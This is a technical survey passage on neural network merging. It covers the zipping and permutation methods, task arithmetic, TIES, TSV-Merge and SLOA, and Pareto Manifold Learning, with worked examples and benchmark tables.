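Least squares and averaging can give different weights even with one unit per network. Suppose the two incoming signals are uncorrelated, with variance 4 in A and 1 in B, and the next weight is 1 in A and 0 in B. The average weight, ½, gives a mean squared error of 1.25. Least squares gives a weight of 0.8, closer to the weight for the signal with the larger variance, and reduces the error to 0.8. Some error remains because the signals have been added, so the same weight applies to both.

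PLeaS can also widen layers. If a layer has d units in each network, PLeaS merges only the k most similar pairs and keeps the other units separate, so the merged layer has 2d − k units. ZipIt! uses the original width up to the stopping layer and twice that width afterwards, whereas PLeaS can choose k separately for each layer. Nasery and colleagues choose the values by measuring how much merging each layer reduces accuracy on ImageNet, then solving for the best combination within a given compute budget.

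They merged pairs of ResNet-50 networks for the same four dog, pet and bird collections. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the four collections, using each task's original head.

| Compute | Git Re-Basin | ZipIt! | PLeaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 36.1 | 49.6 | 60.0 |
| 1.2× | – | 69.6 | 74.6 |
| 1.55× | – | 75.9 | 77.9 |
| 1.8× | – | 78.4 | 79.1 |

The original networks, kept separate, average 81.4% accuracy at 2×. PLeaS has its largest advantage at small sizes, and 20% more compute recovers most of the lost accuracy. In a test that trained new heads on the merged features, using ImageNet images instead of the task images lowered accuracy by less than 4 points at 1×.

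These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, however, rather than trained from scratch. Nasery and colleagues took one ResNet-50 that was already pretrained, pretrained a second themselves, and fine-tuned copies of both on the four collections. Each merged pair combines a copy of one with a copy of the other. The two started from different weights, but both had learned the same 1,000 classes, so they probably shared many more features than two networks with nothing in common. The results are therefore a favourable case for merging.

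### Retraining between layers

Five years before ZipIt!, He, Zhou and Thiele (2018) merged networks for different tasks to save memory on phones (*Multi-Task Zipping via Layer-wise Neuron Sharing*). Their method merges one layer at a time, starting from the input, and retrains after each layer.

To merge two units, it gives them the same incoming weights and chooses those weights so that the error rises as little as possible. If H_A and H_B measure how sharply each network's error curves when its weights change, the smallest possible rise is

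½ (w_A − w_B)ᵀ (H_A⁻¹ + H_B⁻¹)⁻¹ (w_A − w_B).

With a single weight and curvatures of 3 in A and 1 in B, the shared weight is ¾w_A + ¼w_B, which is closer to w_A because the error depends more on that weight. The method merges the pairs of units that raise the error least when merged, and can leave the other units specific to their tasks.

He and colleagues applied this to two VGG-16 networks, one for ImageNet and one that recognises 40 attributes of celebrity faces. When the networks shared all hidden layers, the error rose from 10.3% to 14.1% on ImageNet (counting an answer as right if it is among the network's top five guesses) and from 8.5% to 11.1% on faces. Training a network of the same shape on both tasks together gave errors of 14.9% and 13.3%. When the networks shared only about 40% of the weights, both errors stayed within half a percentage point of the originals after 20,650 retraining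 steps, compared with at least 370,000 steps to train one VGG-16 from scratch.

Retraining matters most in the network's deeper layers. Merging the last convolutional layer raised the ImageNet error to 36.1%, and 1,000 steps of retraining brought it back to 13.4%. However, retraining needs labelled data for both tasks, while ZipIt! and PLeaS do not.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Crisostomi sorts research on merging into five settings, none of which combines different starting weights with different tasks, but a few recent papers address this case.

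*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* reverses the aim of reordering. Earlier methods put similar units together, whereas this one looks for an order in which the two networks disturb each other least. If W_A and W_B are the next layer's weights and a_A and a_B the current activations, it chooses the permutation P that minimises the average of

‖W_A P a_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ a_A‖².

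Each term measures how strongly one network's weights respond to the other network's signals. In the idle-unit example at the end of the section on reordering, this score is zero when working units are paired with idle ones, so the method finds the pairing that weight matching and activation matching both miss. It then adds the weights instead of averaging them, which keeps both sets of signals at full strength.

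The paper merges networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and networks for different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes. With a ResNet-20 at 16 times the standard width, the merged network reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% from averaging the original networks' outputs. In the other cases, the merged network scored slightly below output averaging and well above ZipIt!. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in every case. The CIFAR test is easier than it sounds because the merged network has only five outputs, each standing for two different classes, so it doesn't have to identify which half an image belongs to.

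In *Model Fusion via Retrofitting*, Luenam, Spanopoulos and colleagues (2025) merge two networks one layer at a time. They group the units of both networks, with one group for each unit in the merged layer, and average each group, giving more weight to units that matter more to the predictions. They then fit the merged layer to reproduce these averages, using least squares or gradient descent.

They tested this on Vision Transformers, each trained on a different half of the CIFAR-100 classes. Over all 100 classes, the original networks had accuracies of 38.6% and 37.2%, the ensemble 63.7% and the merged network 54.5%. An earlier transformer-merging method based on optimal transport reached at most 4.4%. The images used for fitting came from only one of the two halves, as they would if two hospitals could not exchange data. In a medical test on blood cells, one network was trained on white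 cells and the other on red-cell precursors and platelets. Merging them with 400 images of white cells gave 91.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the ensemble.

Other work extends zipping and reordering to new kinds of networks. *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) merges networks of different depths by dividing the deeper one into as many segments as the shallower one has layers. *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (2025) applies reordering to the convolutional and transformer layers of a speech network and a music network trained on different data with different objectives.

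### Whether a partly merged network is one network

In the first section, a joint network could have a small output head for each task. In partial zipping, the unmerged layers are also called heads, but they can be most of the network. A standard ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, and its first ten layers hold only about 0.2 million. Zipping those ten layers saves about 10% of the compute of running two networks and less than 1% of the storage. Zipping 22 layers saves about 22% of the compute and 3% of the storage. A partly zipped network like this is closer to two networks that share their early layers than to one network.

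Widening the network raises the same difficulty, because a joint network always exists at twice the original width, with A and B side by side and no connections between them. Whether one network can do both tasks is interesting only near the original size, where the tasks have to share units.

Results vary widely. On the dog, pet and bird collections, merged networks with small heads lose 38 points with ZipIt! in its own tests and 21 points with PLeaS in the easier set-up. But for CIFAR-10 networks at 16 times the standard width, which had plenty of spare units, zipping 19 of the 20 layers gave 89.1% accuracy when predictions were limited to the correct half of the classes, against 94.1% for the originals.

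### What a failed merge says about joint networks

The fully zipped ImageNet network reached only 8.6% accuracy because the merging method failed to find a joint network of the original size, although one exists. Nasery and colleagues report 77.5% accuracy for a single ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include both sets of 200.

Results also vary widely with the search and the quality of the original networks, even when the merged networks have the same architecture and the same kind of split. Luenam and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with better-trained originals, which scored about 82% on their own classes instead of 70 to 74%. In this test, fully zipped networks reached 37.7% and their method reached 58.9%, against 65% for the ensemble.

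It is less clear whether a joint network lies close to the two originals. ZipIt! can fit two networks into one only if each has spare units, and the ResNet-50s seem to have few. Joint training avoids this problem by learning features that serve both tasks, though these may differ from the features of either original. He and colleagues' VGG-16 result is some evidence that a joint network can be close to the originals, because 1,000 retraining steps repaired most of the damage from a bad merge. But the convolutional layers of their face network began from weights pretrained on other images, so the result is not a clean test of networks trained from scratch.

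The searches that come closest to matching the original networks also use the most data. Luenam and colleagues' ImageNet network reached 25.1% accuracy when they fitted it with 1,000 images, 49.2% with 5,000 and 58.9% with 25,000. Fitting each layer to the originals' features by gradient descent is a form of training, although it needs no labels.

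## Adding and averaging copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Networks trained from scratch on different tasks are hard to merge because their units have little in common. Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained network start with the same units in the same order, and Neyshabur and colleagues found no loss barrier on the straight line between two copies fine-tuned on the same task. Averaging or adding weights can therefore combine copies that learned different tasks, though one task's changes can still harm performance on another.

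### Walking part of the way back

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a text description of each class, so it can attempt a new task without any training. It does badly on some tasks, such as reading house numbers. Fine-tuning on such a task repairs the weakness but can damage what CLIP already did well. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy called PAINT:

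1. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network θ₀ on the weak task, which gives θ₁.
2. Build the networks (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ for several values of α between 0 and 1.
3. Measure the accuracy of each on held-out images from the weak task and from tasks that CLIP already handles.
4. Keep the network with the best average.

On nine tasks where CLIP did poorly, PAINT raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points while keeping ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original. It worked better with larger CLIP models. PAINT chooses one mixing weight α per model, but one could also keep both the original and fine-tuned weights and choose the trade-off later.

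A point partway along the line can be good at both tasks for the same reason as a point between two fine-tuned copies. If each task's loss rises as a parabola from its own end of the line, the midpoint has only a quarter of the far end's increase in loss on the old task and keeps three quarters of the improvement on the new one.

*DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) scaled the change that fine-tuning had made to CLIP by factors from 0 to 3 on eight image tasks. Accuracy on the fine-tuned task stayed the same or improved over a broad range of factors below 1, which move the network back toward its pretrained weights. At a factor of 3, accuracy was lower than that of the pretrained network on every task.

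Practitioners also use this interpolation on language models. Crisostomi cites models that were fine-tuned on animal sounds or robot control and regained their ability to follow instructions when merged with the original model.

### Adding changes instead of averaging networks

To combine several fine-tuned copies, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The task vector of task t is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones:

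τ_t = θ_t − θ₀.

Task arithmetic adds the vectors of all T tasks to the pretrained weights, after multiplying them by one scaling factor λ chosen on validation data:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T).

Setting λ = 1/T gives the plain average of the fine-tuned networks, while λ = 1 adds each task's full change. Subtracting a task vector weakens an ability. For example, fine-tuning a language model on toxic text and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model can make it less toxic.

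In the two-valley example of the first section, with losses L₁ = x² and L₂ = (y − 1)², the task vectors from the start (1, 0) are (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging the two fine-tuned networks gives only their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), while adding both task vectors to the start gives the joint network, (0, 1).

The sum is the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are the pretrained network and the two fine-tuned networks, so it is not on the line between the fine-tuned networks. Finding it requires the pretrained weights, because the fine-tuned weights alone do not determine which part of their difference each task caused.

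### The interference term

Addition works here because each task's loss is flat in the direction of the other task's change. In general, the loss of task 1 after adding both vectors is its loss at θ₁ + τ₂. Expanding around θ₁ to second order gives

L₁(θ₁ + τ₂) ≈ L₁(θ₁) + ∇L₁(θ₁)·τ₂ + ½ τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂,

where H₁ is the matrix of second derivatives of L₁ at θ₁. If fine-tuning ran to the end, the gradient is close to zero, so the damage to task 1 is

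I₁ ≈ ½ τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂.

This is the interference that task 2 causes in task 1. It has the same form as the forgetting formula for sequential training, but here τ₂ is the change from the pretrained network instead of from the task 1 network. In the two-valley example, τ₂ points along y, a direction in which L₁ is flat, so the interference is zero.

Now let the task 2 loss be (x + y − 2)², as in the section on continual learning. Fine-tuning from (1, 0) on task 2 changes both weights equally and ends at (1.5, 0.5), so τ₂ = (0.5, 0.5). Adding both vectors to (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25 on task 1 and 1 on task 2. The task 2 loss is the same as before fine-tuning, although the joint network (0, 2) has zero loss on both tasks.

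The scaling factor balances two kinds of damage. With a factor λ, the merged network differs from θ₁ by λτ₂ − (1 − λ)τ₁. If we ignore the cross term, the extra loss on task 1 is

½λ² τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂ + ½(1 − λ)² τ₁ᵀH₁τ₁.

The first part is interference, and the second is the improvement that task 1 loses because its own vector is shorter. If the first curvature term is zero, the best value is λ = 1. If the two curvature terms are equal, the best value is λ = ½, which is plain averaging.

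Averaging becomes worse as tasks are added, even without interference. In this approximation, each of T tasks loses (1 − 1/T)² of its improvement, which is 25% for two tasks, 77% for eight and 90% for twenty. Crisostomi's results for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, follow the same trend. On eight tasks, the pretrained network has a mean accuracy of 48.3%, and the plain average of the fine-tuned networks raises it to 66.3%. On twenty tasks, averaging raises it only from 56.1% to 61.0%. Separate fine-tuned networks score above 91% in both cases.

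Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2023) describe a stronger condition called weight disentanglement, under which each task vector changes the network's outputs only on inputs from its own task. They found that this property comes from large-scale pretraining and is absent at random initialisation. They strengthened it by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network, which raised the accuracy of merged CLIP models by up to 5 points. This method does not help with networks already fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

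### Pairs of tasks

Merging two fine-tuned copies with well-chosen coefficients preserves nearly all of their performance on the two tasks. In *DivMerge*, Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, separately on each of seven text-classification tasks and merged all 21 pairs. They also merged six pairs of T5 models that other people had fine-tuned to generate text. The table gives the merged model's score as a percentage of the separate models' scores.

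| Method | Classification pairs | Generation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| TIES | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| DivMerge, one coefficient per task | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| DivMerge, one coefficient per task and layer | 99.2 | 98.9 |

DivMerge chooses the coefficients of task arithmetic by comparing outputs. On inputs from each task, it measures how far the merged model's probabilities q are from the probabilities p of the model fine-tuned for that task. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

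JS(p, q) = ½KL(p ‖ m) + ½KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2,

where KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p log(p/m) over all possible outputs. The divergence is zero when p and q agree. Gradient descent then changes the coefficients, but no other weights, to make the total divergence over the tasks as small as possible. The method needs inputs from each task but no correct answers, and in a test on three pairs it beat the methods that use no data with as few as 25 examples.

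Adjusting the coefficients does not always solve the problem. In the example with interference, the coefficients 3 and 4 give exactly the joint network, since (1, 0) + 3(−1, 0) + 4(0.5, 0.5) = (0, 2), but two task vectors can reach every point there only because the example has two weights. In a network with millions of weights, the joint network may lie outside the plane of the two task vectors. Large coefficients can also do harm, as in the CLIP experiment of Yoshida and colleagues, where tripling a task vector ruined performance on every task.

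Scores also fall as Touayouch and colleagues merge more tasks at once, though more slowly with their method than with the others.

### TIES and conflicting signs

TIES (2023), by Yadav and colleagues, looks for interference one weight at a time. Small changes mostly add noise, and changes of opposite sign cancel. The name stands for trim, elect sign and merge:

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues could remove up to 80% of the changes without a significant loss of performance.
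2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all tasks. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. For each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign.

Suppose the task vectors are (0.9, −0.1, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0.8, 0.05), and trimming keeps the two largest changes in each, leaving (0.9, 0, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0.8, 0). The elected sign is positive for all three weights, so the merged vector is (0.9, 0.8, 0.4). Plain addition would give (0.4, 0.7, 0.45), which reduces the first task's largest change from 0.9 to 0.4.

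TIES keeps the first task's change to the first weight, so that weight goes up by 0.9, although fine-tuning on the second task lowered it by 0.5. This does little harm to the second task if its loss is nearly flat along that weight, but we can't tell how flat the loss is from the size of the change.

The interference formula is a reason to take curvature into account. In *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization*, Moayedikia and Troncoso (2025) record curvature estimates during fine-tuning and use them to choose which changes to keep. On language tasks, this beat choosing by size alone at every level of trimming, and their merged models scored 1.6% above strong alternatives.

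### Task singular vectors

TIES treats the weights as one long list, although most of them belong to matrices that multiply a layer's input. Crisostomi's method TSV-Merge, developed with Gargiulo and colleagues, works on these matrices. Let Δ_i be the change that task i made to one weight matrix. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces,

Δ_i = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of decreasing size σ. Each piece responds to one pattern v in the layer's input by adding σu to its output. Crisostomi calls the directions u and v task singular vectors.

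In ViT-B/32, keeping 3% of the pieces for each task lowered the average accuracy over twenty tasks by only 1.5%.

Interference occurs when the pieces of different tasks respond to similar patterns or produce similar outputs. Suppose task 1's piece responds to the pattern (1, 0) and task 2's piece to (0.6, 0.8), each with strength 1 and with perpendicular outputs. An input (1, 0) from task 1 should trigger only the first piece, but it also triggers the second with strength 0.6, the dot product of the two patterns.

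TSV-Merge reduces this overlap in four steps for each matrix:

1. Decompose every task's change and keep the largest 1/T of its pieces.
2. Put the kept u vectors of all tasks side by side in a matrix U, and the v vectors in V.
3. Replace U and V with the closest matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.
4. Rebuild the merged change with the original sizes σ, and add it to the pretrained weights.

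In the example, step 3 turns each pattern by about 18 degrees, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The input (1, 0) now triggers its own piece with strength 0.95 and the other with strength 0.32. The unwanted response has almost halved, while the wanted response has fallen by only 5%.

Trimming makes room for this correction. A matrix with n input directions can hold at most n perpendicular patterns, but twenty tasks with n patterns each would need room for 20n. Keeping 1/T of each task's patterns, where T is the number of tasks, leaves at most n in total. Crisostomi tested trimming and the correction separately on ViT-B/32. The figures are accuracies as a percentage of the separate networks' accuracies.

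| Version | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 76.5 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Trimming only | 75.2 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| Perpendicular directions only | 82.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Both (TSV-Merge) | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

Trimming alone slightly hurts performance, but it makes the second part much more effective. The method works best with a scaling factor of 1, so it needs no validation data.

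Tasks overlap more in the early layers than in the deeper ones, probably because they share general early features. These shared features made merging easier in ZipIt!, but in fine-tuned copies they mean that several tasks have changed the same directions.

### Eight, fourteen and twenty tasks

The standard benchmark for merging CLIP models has eight image tasks, including classifying car models, textures, satellite pictures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Longer versions have 14 and 20. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ViT-B/32. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

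| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.3 | 65.4 | 61.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| TIES | 71.7 | 67.6 | 62.8 |
| TSV-Merge | 83.0 | 79.1 | 73.7 |
| SLOA | 84.9 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| Separate fine-tuned networks | 90.4 | 89.3 | 89.8 |

Resolving sign conflicts improves task arithmetic by about two points, and separating directions improves it by about 13. With twenty tasks, task arithmetic is no better than averaging.

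SLOA, the method of Maurya and colleagues, merges a network's components in the order they run. Merging the early layers changes the signals that reach the later ones, so SLOA feeds 256 unlabelled images per task through the partly merged network before it merges each component. It then solves for weights that make the component respond to the changed signals as the separate networks responded to the original ones. It also merges the query and key matrices of each attention head as one product, which avoids averaging different matrices that compute the same function. Maurya and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the sequential order. SLOA's lead over TSV-Merge grows from 2 points with eight tasks to 6 points with twenty.

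These scores depend on knowing which task each image belongs to. Crisostomi's MASS doesn't need this information. It runs an image through a merged network, finds the tasks whose singular vectors best account for the network's activations, merges only those tasks and runs the image again. This reaches up to 98% of the separate networks' accuracy, with about twice the storage and computation of one network. But MASS builds a new network for each input, so it doesn't give a single set of weights for all tasks.

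### The gap to joint training

Yoshida and colleagues also trained one CLIP network on all eight tasks together. Their fine-tuned copies differ from those of Maurya and colleagues, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those in the previous table. ViT-L/14 is a much larger version of CLIP.

| Network | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 84.0 |
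| TIES | 74.0 | 85.0 |
| TSV-Merge | 83.3 | 90.5 |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5 | 91.7 |
| Joint training | 87.8 | 92.6 |
| Separate networks | 89.9 | 93.7 |

Task arithmetic falls 17 points short of joint training on the small network and 9 points short on the large one. WUDI-Merging, the best method here that produces a single fixed network for all tasks, comes within 2.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. Joint training finds such a network in both cases, so the remaining gap comes from the merging methods and the copies they start from. WUDI-Merging's gap is small enough that merging is a reasonable choice when the datasets cannot be combined.

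### Task vectors as approximate gradients

Crisostomi's thesis explains why adding task vectors resembles joint training. If fine-tuning on task t takes a single gradient step on the whole dataset, the task vector is −η∇L_t(θ₀), where η is the learning rate, L_t is the task's loss and θ₀ is the pretrained weights. Adding all the task vectors to θ₀ therefore gives the same weights as one gradient descent step on the sum of the losses.

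The two procedures differ from the second step on, because each separate network computes its next gradient at weights that lack the other tasks' updates, while joint training computes every gradient at the shared weights. Crisostomi proves that the difference is of order η² and depends on the curvature of the losses.

The example with losses x² and (x + y − 2)² makes the divergence visible. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the weights are:

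| | Joint training | Separate training, then adding |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) |
| After 2 steps | (0.96, 0.36) | (0.96, 0.32) |
| At the end | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Training on task 2 alone raises both x and y. The increase in x removes part of the task 2 loss, so y stops rising too soon. In joint training, the task 1 loss pushes x down, so y has to rise further.

Longer fine-tuning can improve each copy but make its task vector a worse guide to joint training. In Crisostomi's CLIP experiments, copies fine-tuned for one pass over the data merged about as well as fully trained copies, although the fully trained copies were better at their own tasks. Earlier work cited in Crisostomi's thesis found that shorter fine-tuning gave better merges. The training path changes direction gradually. Its cosine similarity to the first pass is above 0.8 after two passes and above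 0.6 after ten.

The proof covers gradient descent on the whole dataset, but one pass of ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps on small batches. The exact equality therefore does not apply to the one-pass networks in the experiment, and the theory explains their behaviour only roughly.

### Merging several times during training

If task vectors go out of date as training continues, one can merge earlier and continue training from the merged model. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five rounds of this with a single merge at the end, using the same total amount of training. In each round, a separate copy of the model trained briefly on each task, and the copies were then merged to start the next round. The experiments used language models of 2 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics, understanding several languages, and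 safety.

On Llama-3.2-3B, repeated merging raised the average score of task arithmetic from 0.71 to 0.86 and that of TIES from 0.88 to 0.94. The scores are normalised for task difficulty. On Qwen-3-4B, however, TIES did slightly worse with repeated merging (1.09 against 1.11). On Llama-3.1-8B, task arithmetic improved on average, but its safety score dropped from 0.92 to 0.51.

The paper's own method, METIS, gives more weight to tasks that the last merge damaged. For each task, it measures how much the loss falls when that task's copy continues training from the merged model. A large fall means the merge had lost much of the ability to do that task. If the falls are 1 and 0 on two tasks, and the setting that controls how sharply the weights differ is 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. METIS had the highest average score on all four models.

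If each round were a single gradient step, averaging the copies would be the same as joint training on the average loss, so repeated merging moves toward joint training. The datasets can still stay in separate places, but all tasks must train at the same time, so the method loses merging's advantage of being able to combine models that are already finished.

Im and colleagues also tested abilities that none of the four tasks had trained. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.75, while a single task-arithmetic merge scored 0.55 and METIS scored 0.60. Merging can damage the pretrained network's existing abilities as well as the fine-tuned tasks, and PAINT checks for this explicitly.

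### Conditioning task vectors before the merge

Most benchmarks use copies that one team fine-tuned in the same way. Models downloaded from different sources vary more, and Yoshida and colleagues found two differences that make merging fail.

Merging also depends on the length of the task vectors. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 made the vectors five to seven times longer. When only one of eight tasks used the higher rate, the accuracy of merged models fell by up to 14%. The interference formula explains this drop more directly than Yoshida and colleagues do. Interference grows with the square of the length, so a vector six times longer causes 36 times as much interference if its direction stays the same. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the drop to direction, since the sum of a short and a long vector points almost the same way as the long one, but that sum still contains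 the whole short vector.

Low confidence harms merging even more. Label smoothing trains a network to give the right class a probability of about 90% instead of 100%, which makes its confidence more realistic. When all eight copies were trained with it, merged accuracy fell by up to 24%. Merging probably changes a network's answer more easily when the margin between its top two classes is small.

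DisTaC corrects both problems before merging by briefly retraining the copies on unlabelled data:

1. If a task vector is too long, shrink it to the average length of the others.
2. Train the shortened copy to reproduce the outputs of the original copy, with a penalty that keeps the weights near their new position.
3. If confidence is too low, divide the new copy's raw outputs by 10 during this training, but leave the original's outputs undivided. To match them, the new copy has to produce larger raw outputs, which makes it more confident once the division is removed.

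DisTaC takes 500 training steps per copy. It raised the accuracy of TSV-Merge on ViT-B/32 from 72.2% to 82.9% when one vector was too long, and from 60.7% to 81.5% when the copies were unconfident. The standard set-up gives 83.3%. With unconfident copies, however, DisTaC lowered the accuracy of Iso-CTS, which evens out the sizes of the singular directions, from 72.5% to 69.0%.

### Small networks have less room

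The larger CLIP network lost less in merging than the smaller one, and Im and colleagues found that scores generally rose with size across Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (Seo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) studies a compact network for a robot that moves through crowds. The two tasks are predicting where people will walk and planning the robot's own path.

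The weights were ranked by how much each task had changed them. Of the weights in the top 10% for either task, 8.35% were in the top 10% for both. For the top 50%, the figure was 39.25%. Much of this rise comes simply from selecting more weights. Random selection would give overlaps of about 5% and 33%, so the two tasks share only somewhat more weights than expected by chance.

The performance measurements are better evidence of interference. When only one task's changes were added to the pretrained network, performance kept improving as more were added. When 40% of the other task's changes were also present, performance levelled off early and was much lower. Earlier work on large models had found that keeping 10% of a task vector, or even 1%, could preserve performance on a single task. A small network needs a larger share of its weights for each task, which leaves less room for both.

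Seo and colleagues therefore train the two copies on separate sets of weights. They assign weights to the tasks in turn, giving each task the unassigned weights with its largest gradients, and each copy updates only its own set. The changes can still interfere when merged. In the example with losses x² and (x + y − 2)², suppose the task 1 copy updates only x and the task 2 copy updates only y. From (1, 0), the copies end at (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with zero loss on its own task. Adding both changes gives (0, 1), where the task 2 loss is 1, because y = 1 gives zero loss on task 2 only if x stays at 1. Seo and colleagues saw a similar effect in their network, where merging only a small fraction of each copy's changes, the largest ones, worked better than merging all of them.

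### Three skills in one language model

Maurya and colleagues merged three versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion weights. The versions had been fine-tuned for mathematics, programming and following instructions using LoRA, which changes each weight matrix only by adding the product of two much smaller matrices. The table gives scores out of 100 on a standard test of each skill.

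| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that skill | 65.5 | 32.9 | 66.2 |
| Plain average | 40.1 | 18.3 | 40.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 59.0 | 15.9 | 42.7 |
| TIES | 48.1 | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| TSV-Merge | 58.0 | 18.3 | 42.1 |
| SLOA | 58.6 | 28.1 | 57.9 |

Each specialist does poorly on the other specialists' tasks. The mathematics model, for example, solved none of the programming problems and scored 15.5 on instruction following. Each merged model is more versatile than any specialist, but task arithmetic keeps most of the mathematics skill and loses about half of the programming skill. SLOA keeps about 85% or more of each skill. TSV-Merge has almost no advantage over task arithmetic here, although it has a large lead on the image tasks, so a method's rank on the CLIP benchmark does not reliably predict how well it merges language models.

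## Training a whole line of networks that trade one task against another

Each merge in the previous section produces one network with a fixed balance between the tasks. If no network can do both tasks perfectly, the right balance depends on how much each task matters to the user. In *Pareto Manifold Learning*, Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2022) train a straight line of networks in one run. One end of the line favours the first task and the other end favours the second, and the user picks a network from the line after training.

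### The Pareto front

One network dominates another if its loss is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. A network that no other network dominates is Pareto optimal, and all such networks together form the Pareto front. Changing a network on the front can lower its loss on one task only by raising its loss on another.

Take the losses

L₁ = x² + 0.1y² and L₂ = 0.1(x − 1)² + (y − 1)².

This is the two-valley landscape from the first section with a small extra term in each loss, so task 1 now depends slightly on y and task 2 slightly on x. Task 1 has zero loss only at (0, 0), and task 2 only at (1, 1). Each of these solutions has a loss of 1.1 on the other task, so no network has zero loss on both.

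To find the best compromises, we can give task 2 a weight λ between 0 and 1 and minimise (1 − λ)L₁ + λL₂. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

x = λ/(10 − 9λ) and y = 10λ/(1 + 9λ).

The last column of the table gives the task 2 loss at the point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that has the same task 1 loss.

| λ | Best network | Task 1 loss | Task 2 loss | Task 2 loss on the straight line |
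|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | (0.01, 0.53) | 0.028 | 0.322 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | (0.47, 0.99) | 0.322 | 0.028 | 0.23 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

The best networks lie on the curve y = 100x/(1 + 99x), which climbs steeply from (0, 0) to near (0, 1) and then flattens out toward (1, 1). The straight line meets this curve only at its ends. The best equal compromise is (1/11, 10/11), with a loss of 0.091 on each task, while the midpoint of the line has a loss of 0.275 on each. The loss barrier is zero on both tasks, as in the two-valley example, so it does not measure this gap.

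In a real network, joint training with different values of λ can find points near the front. Each value needs its own training run, so a user with a new preference needs another run.

### Training both ends at once

For two tasks, Pareto Manifold Learning works as follows.

1. Start two networks, θ₁ and θ₂, from different random weights. Each is a complete network with a shared body and a head for every task.
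2. For each batch of data, draw a random t between 0 and 1 and build the network θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂.
3. Run the batch through θ(t) and compute the loss (1 − t)L₁ + tL₂, with the same t.
4. Multiply the gradient by 1 − t to update θ₁ and by t to update θ₂.
5. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

Because the same t sets the mix of weights and the mix of losses, each position on the line corresponds to one balance between the tasks. With three tasks, the networks fill a triangle with three endpoints. In general, they form a simplex, in which every point is a mixture of the endpoints with shares that add up to 1. This method trains the endpoints and keeps the path between them straight, whereas MC-SGD fixes the two endpoints and trains a bend between them.

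We can solve the example exactly because its losses are quadratic. If t is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the best endpoints are (−0.06, 0.64) and (0.36, 1.06).

| Point on the line | Separate training | Trained line |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 end | 0 and 1.1 | 0.045 and 0.244 |
| Midpoint | 0.275 and 0.275 | 0.095 and 0.095 |
| Task 2 end | 1.1 and 0 | 0.244 and 0.045 |

The entries are the losses on task 1 and task 2. Each end loses its perfect score on its own task, but in exchange the midpoint comes within 0.004 of the best equal compromise. The trained line covers only the middle part of the front, so a user who cares only about task 1 would do better with (0, 0).

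The distribution of t controls this trade-off. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter p. At p = 1 all mixtures are equally likely, below 1 most draws fall near the ends, and above 1 most fall near the middle. At p = 0 every draw is an end, so the method trains two separate networks. On pictures of two digits, the loss barrier between these two networks was high, as it usually is between independently trained networks. At p = 0.1 the ends were more specialised and the networks in the middle were worse. At p = 100 the two ends became nearly the same network, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 on one dataset. The main experiments use p of 1 or more.

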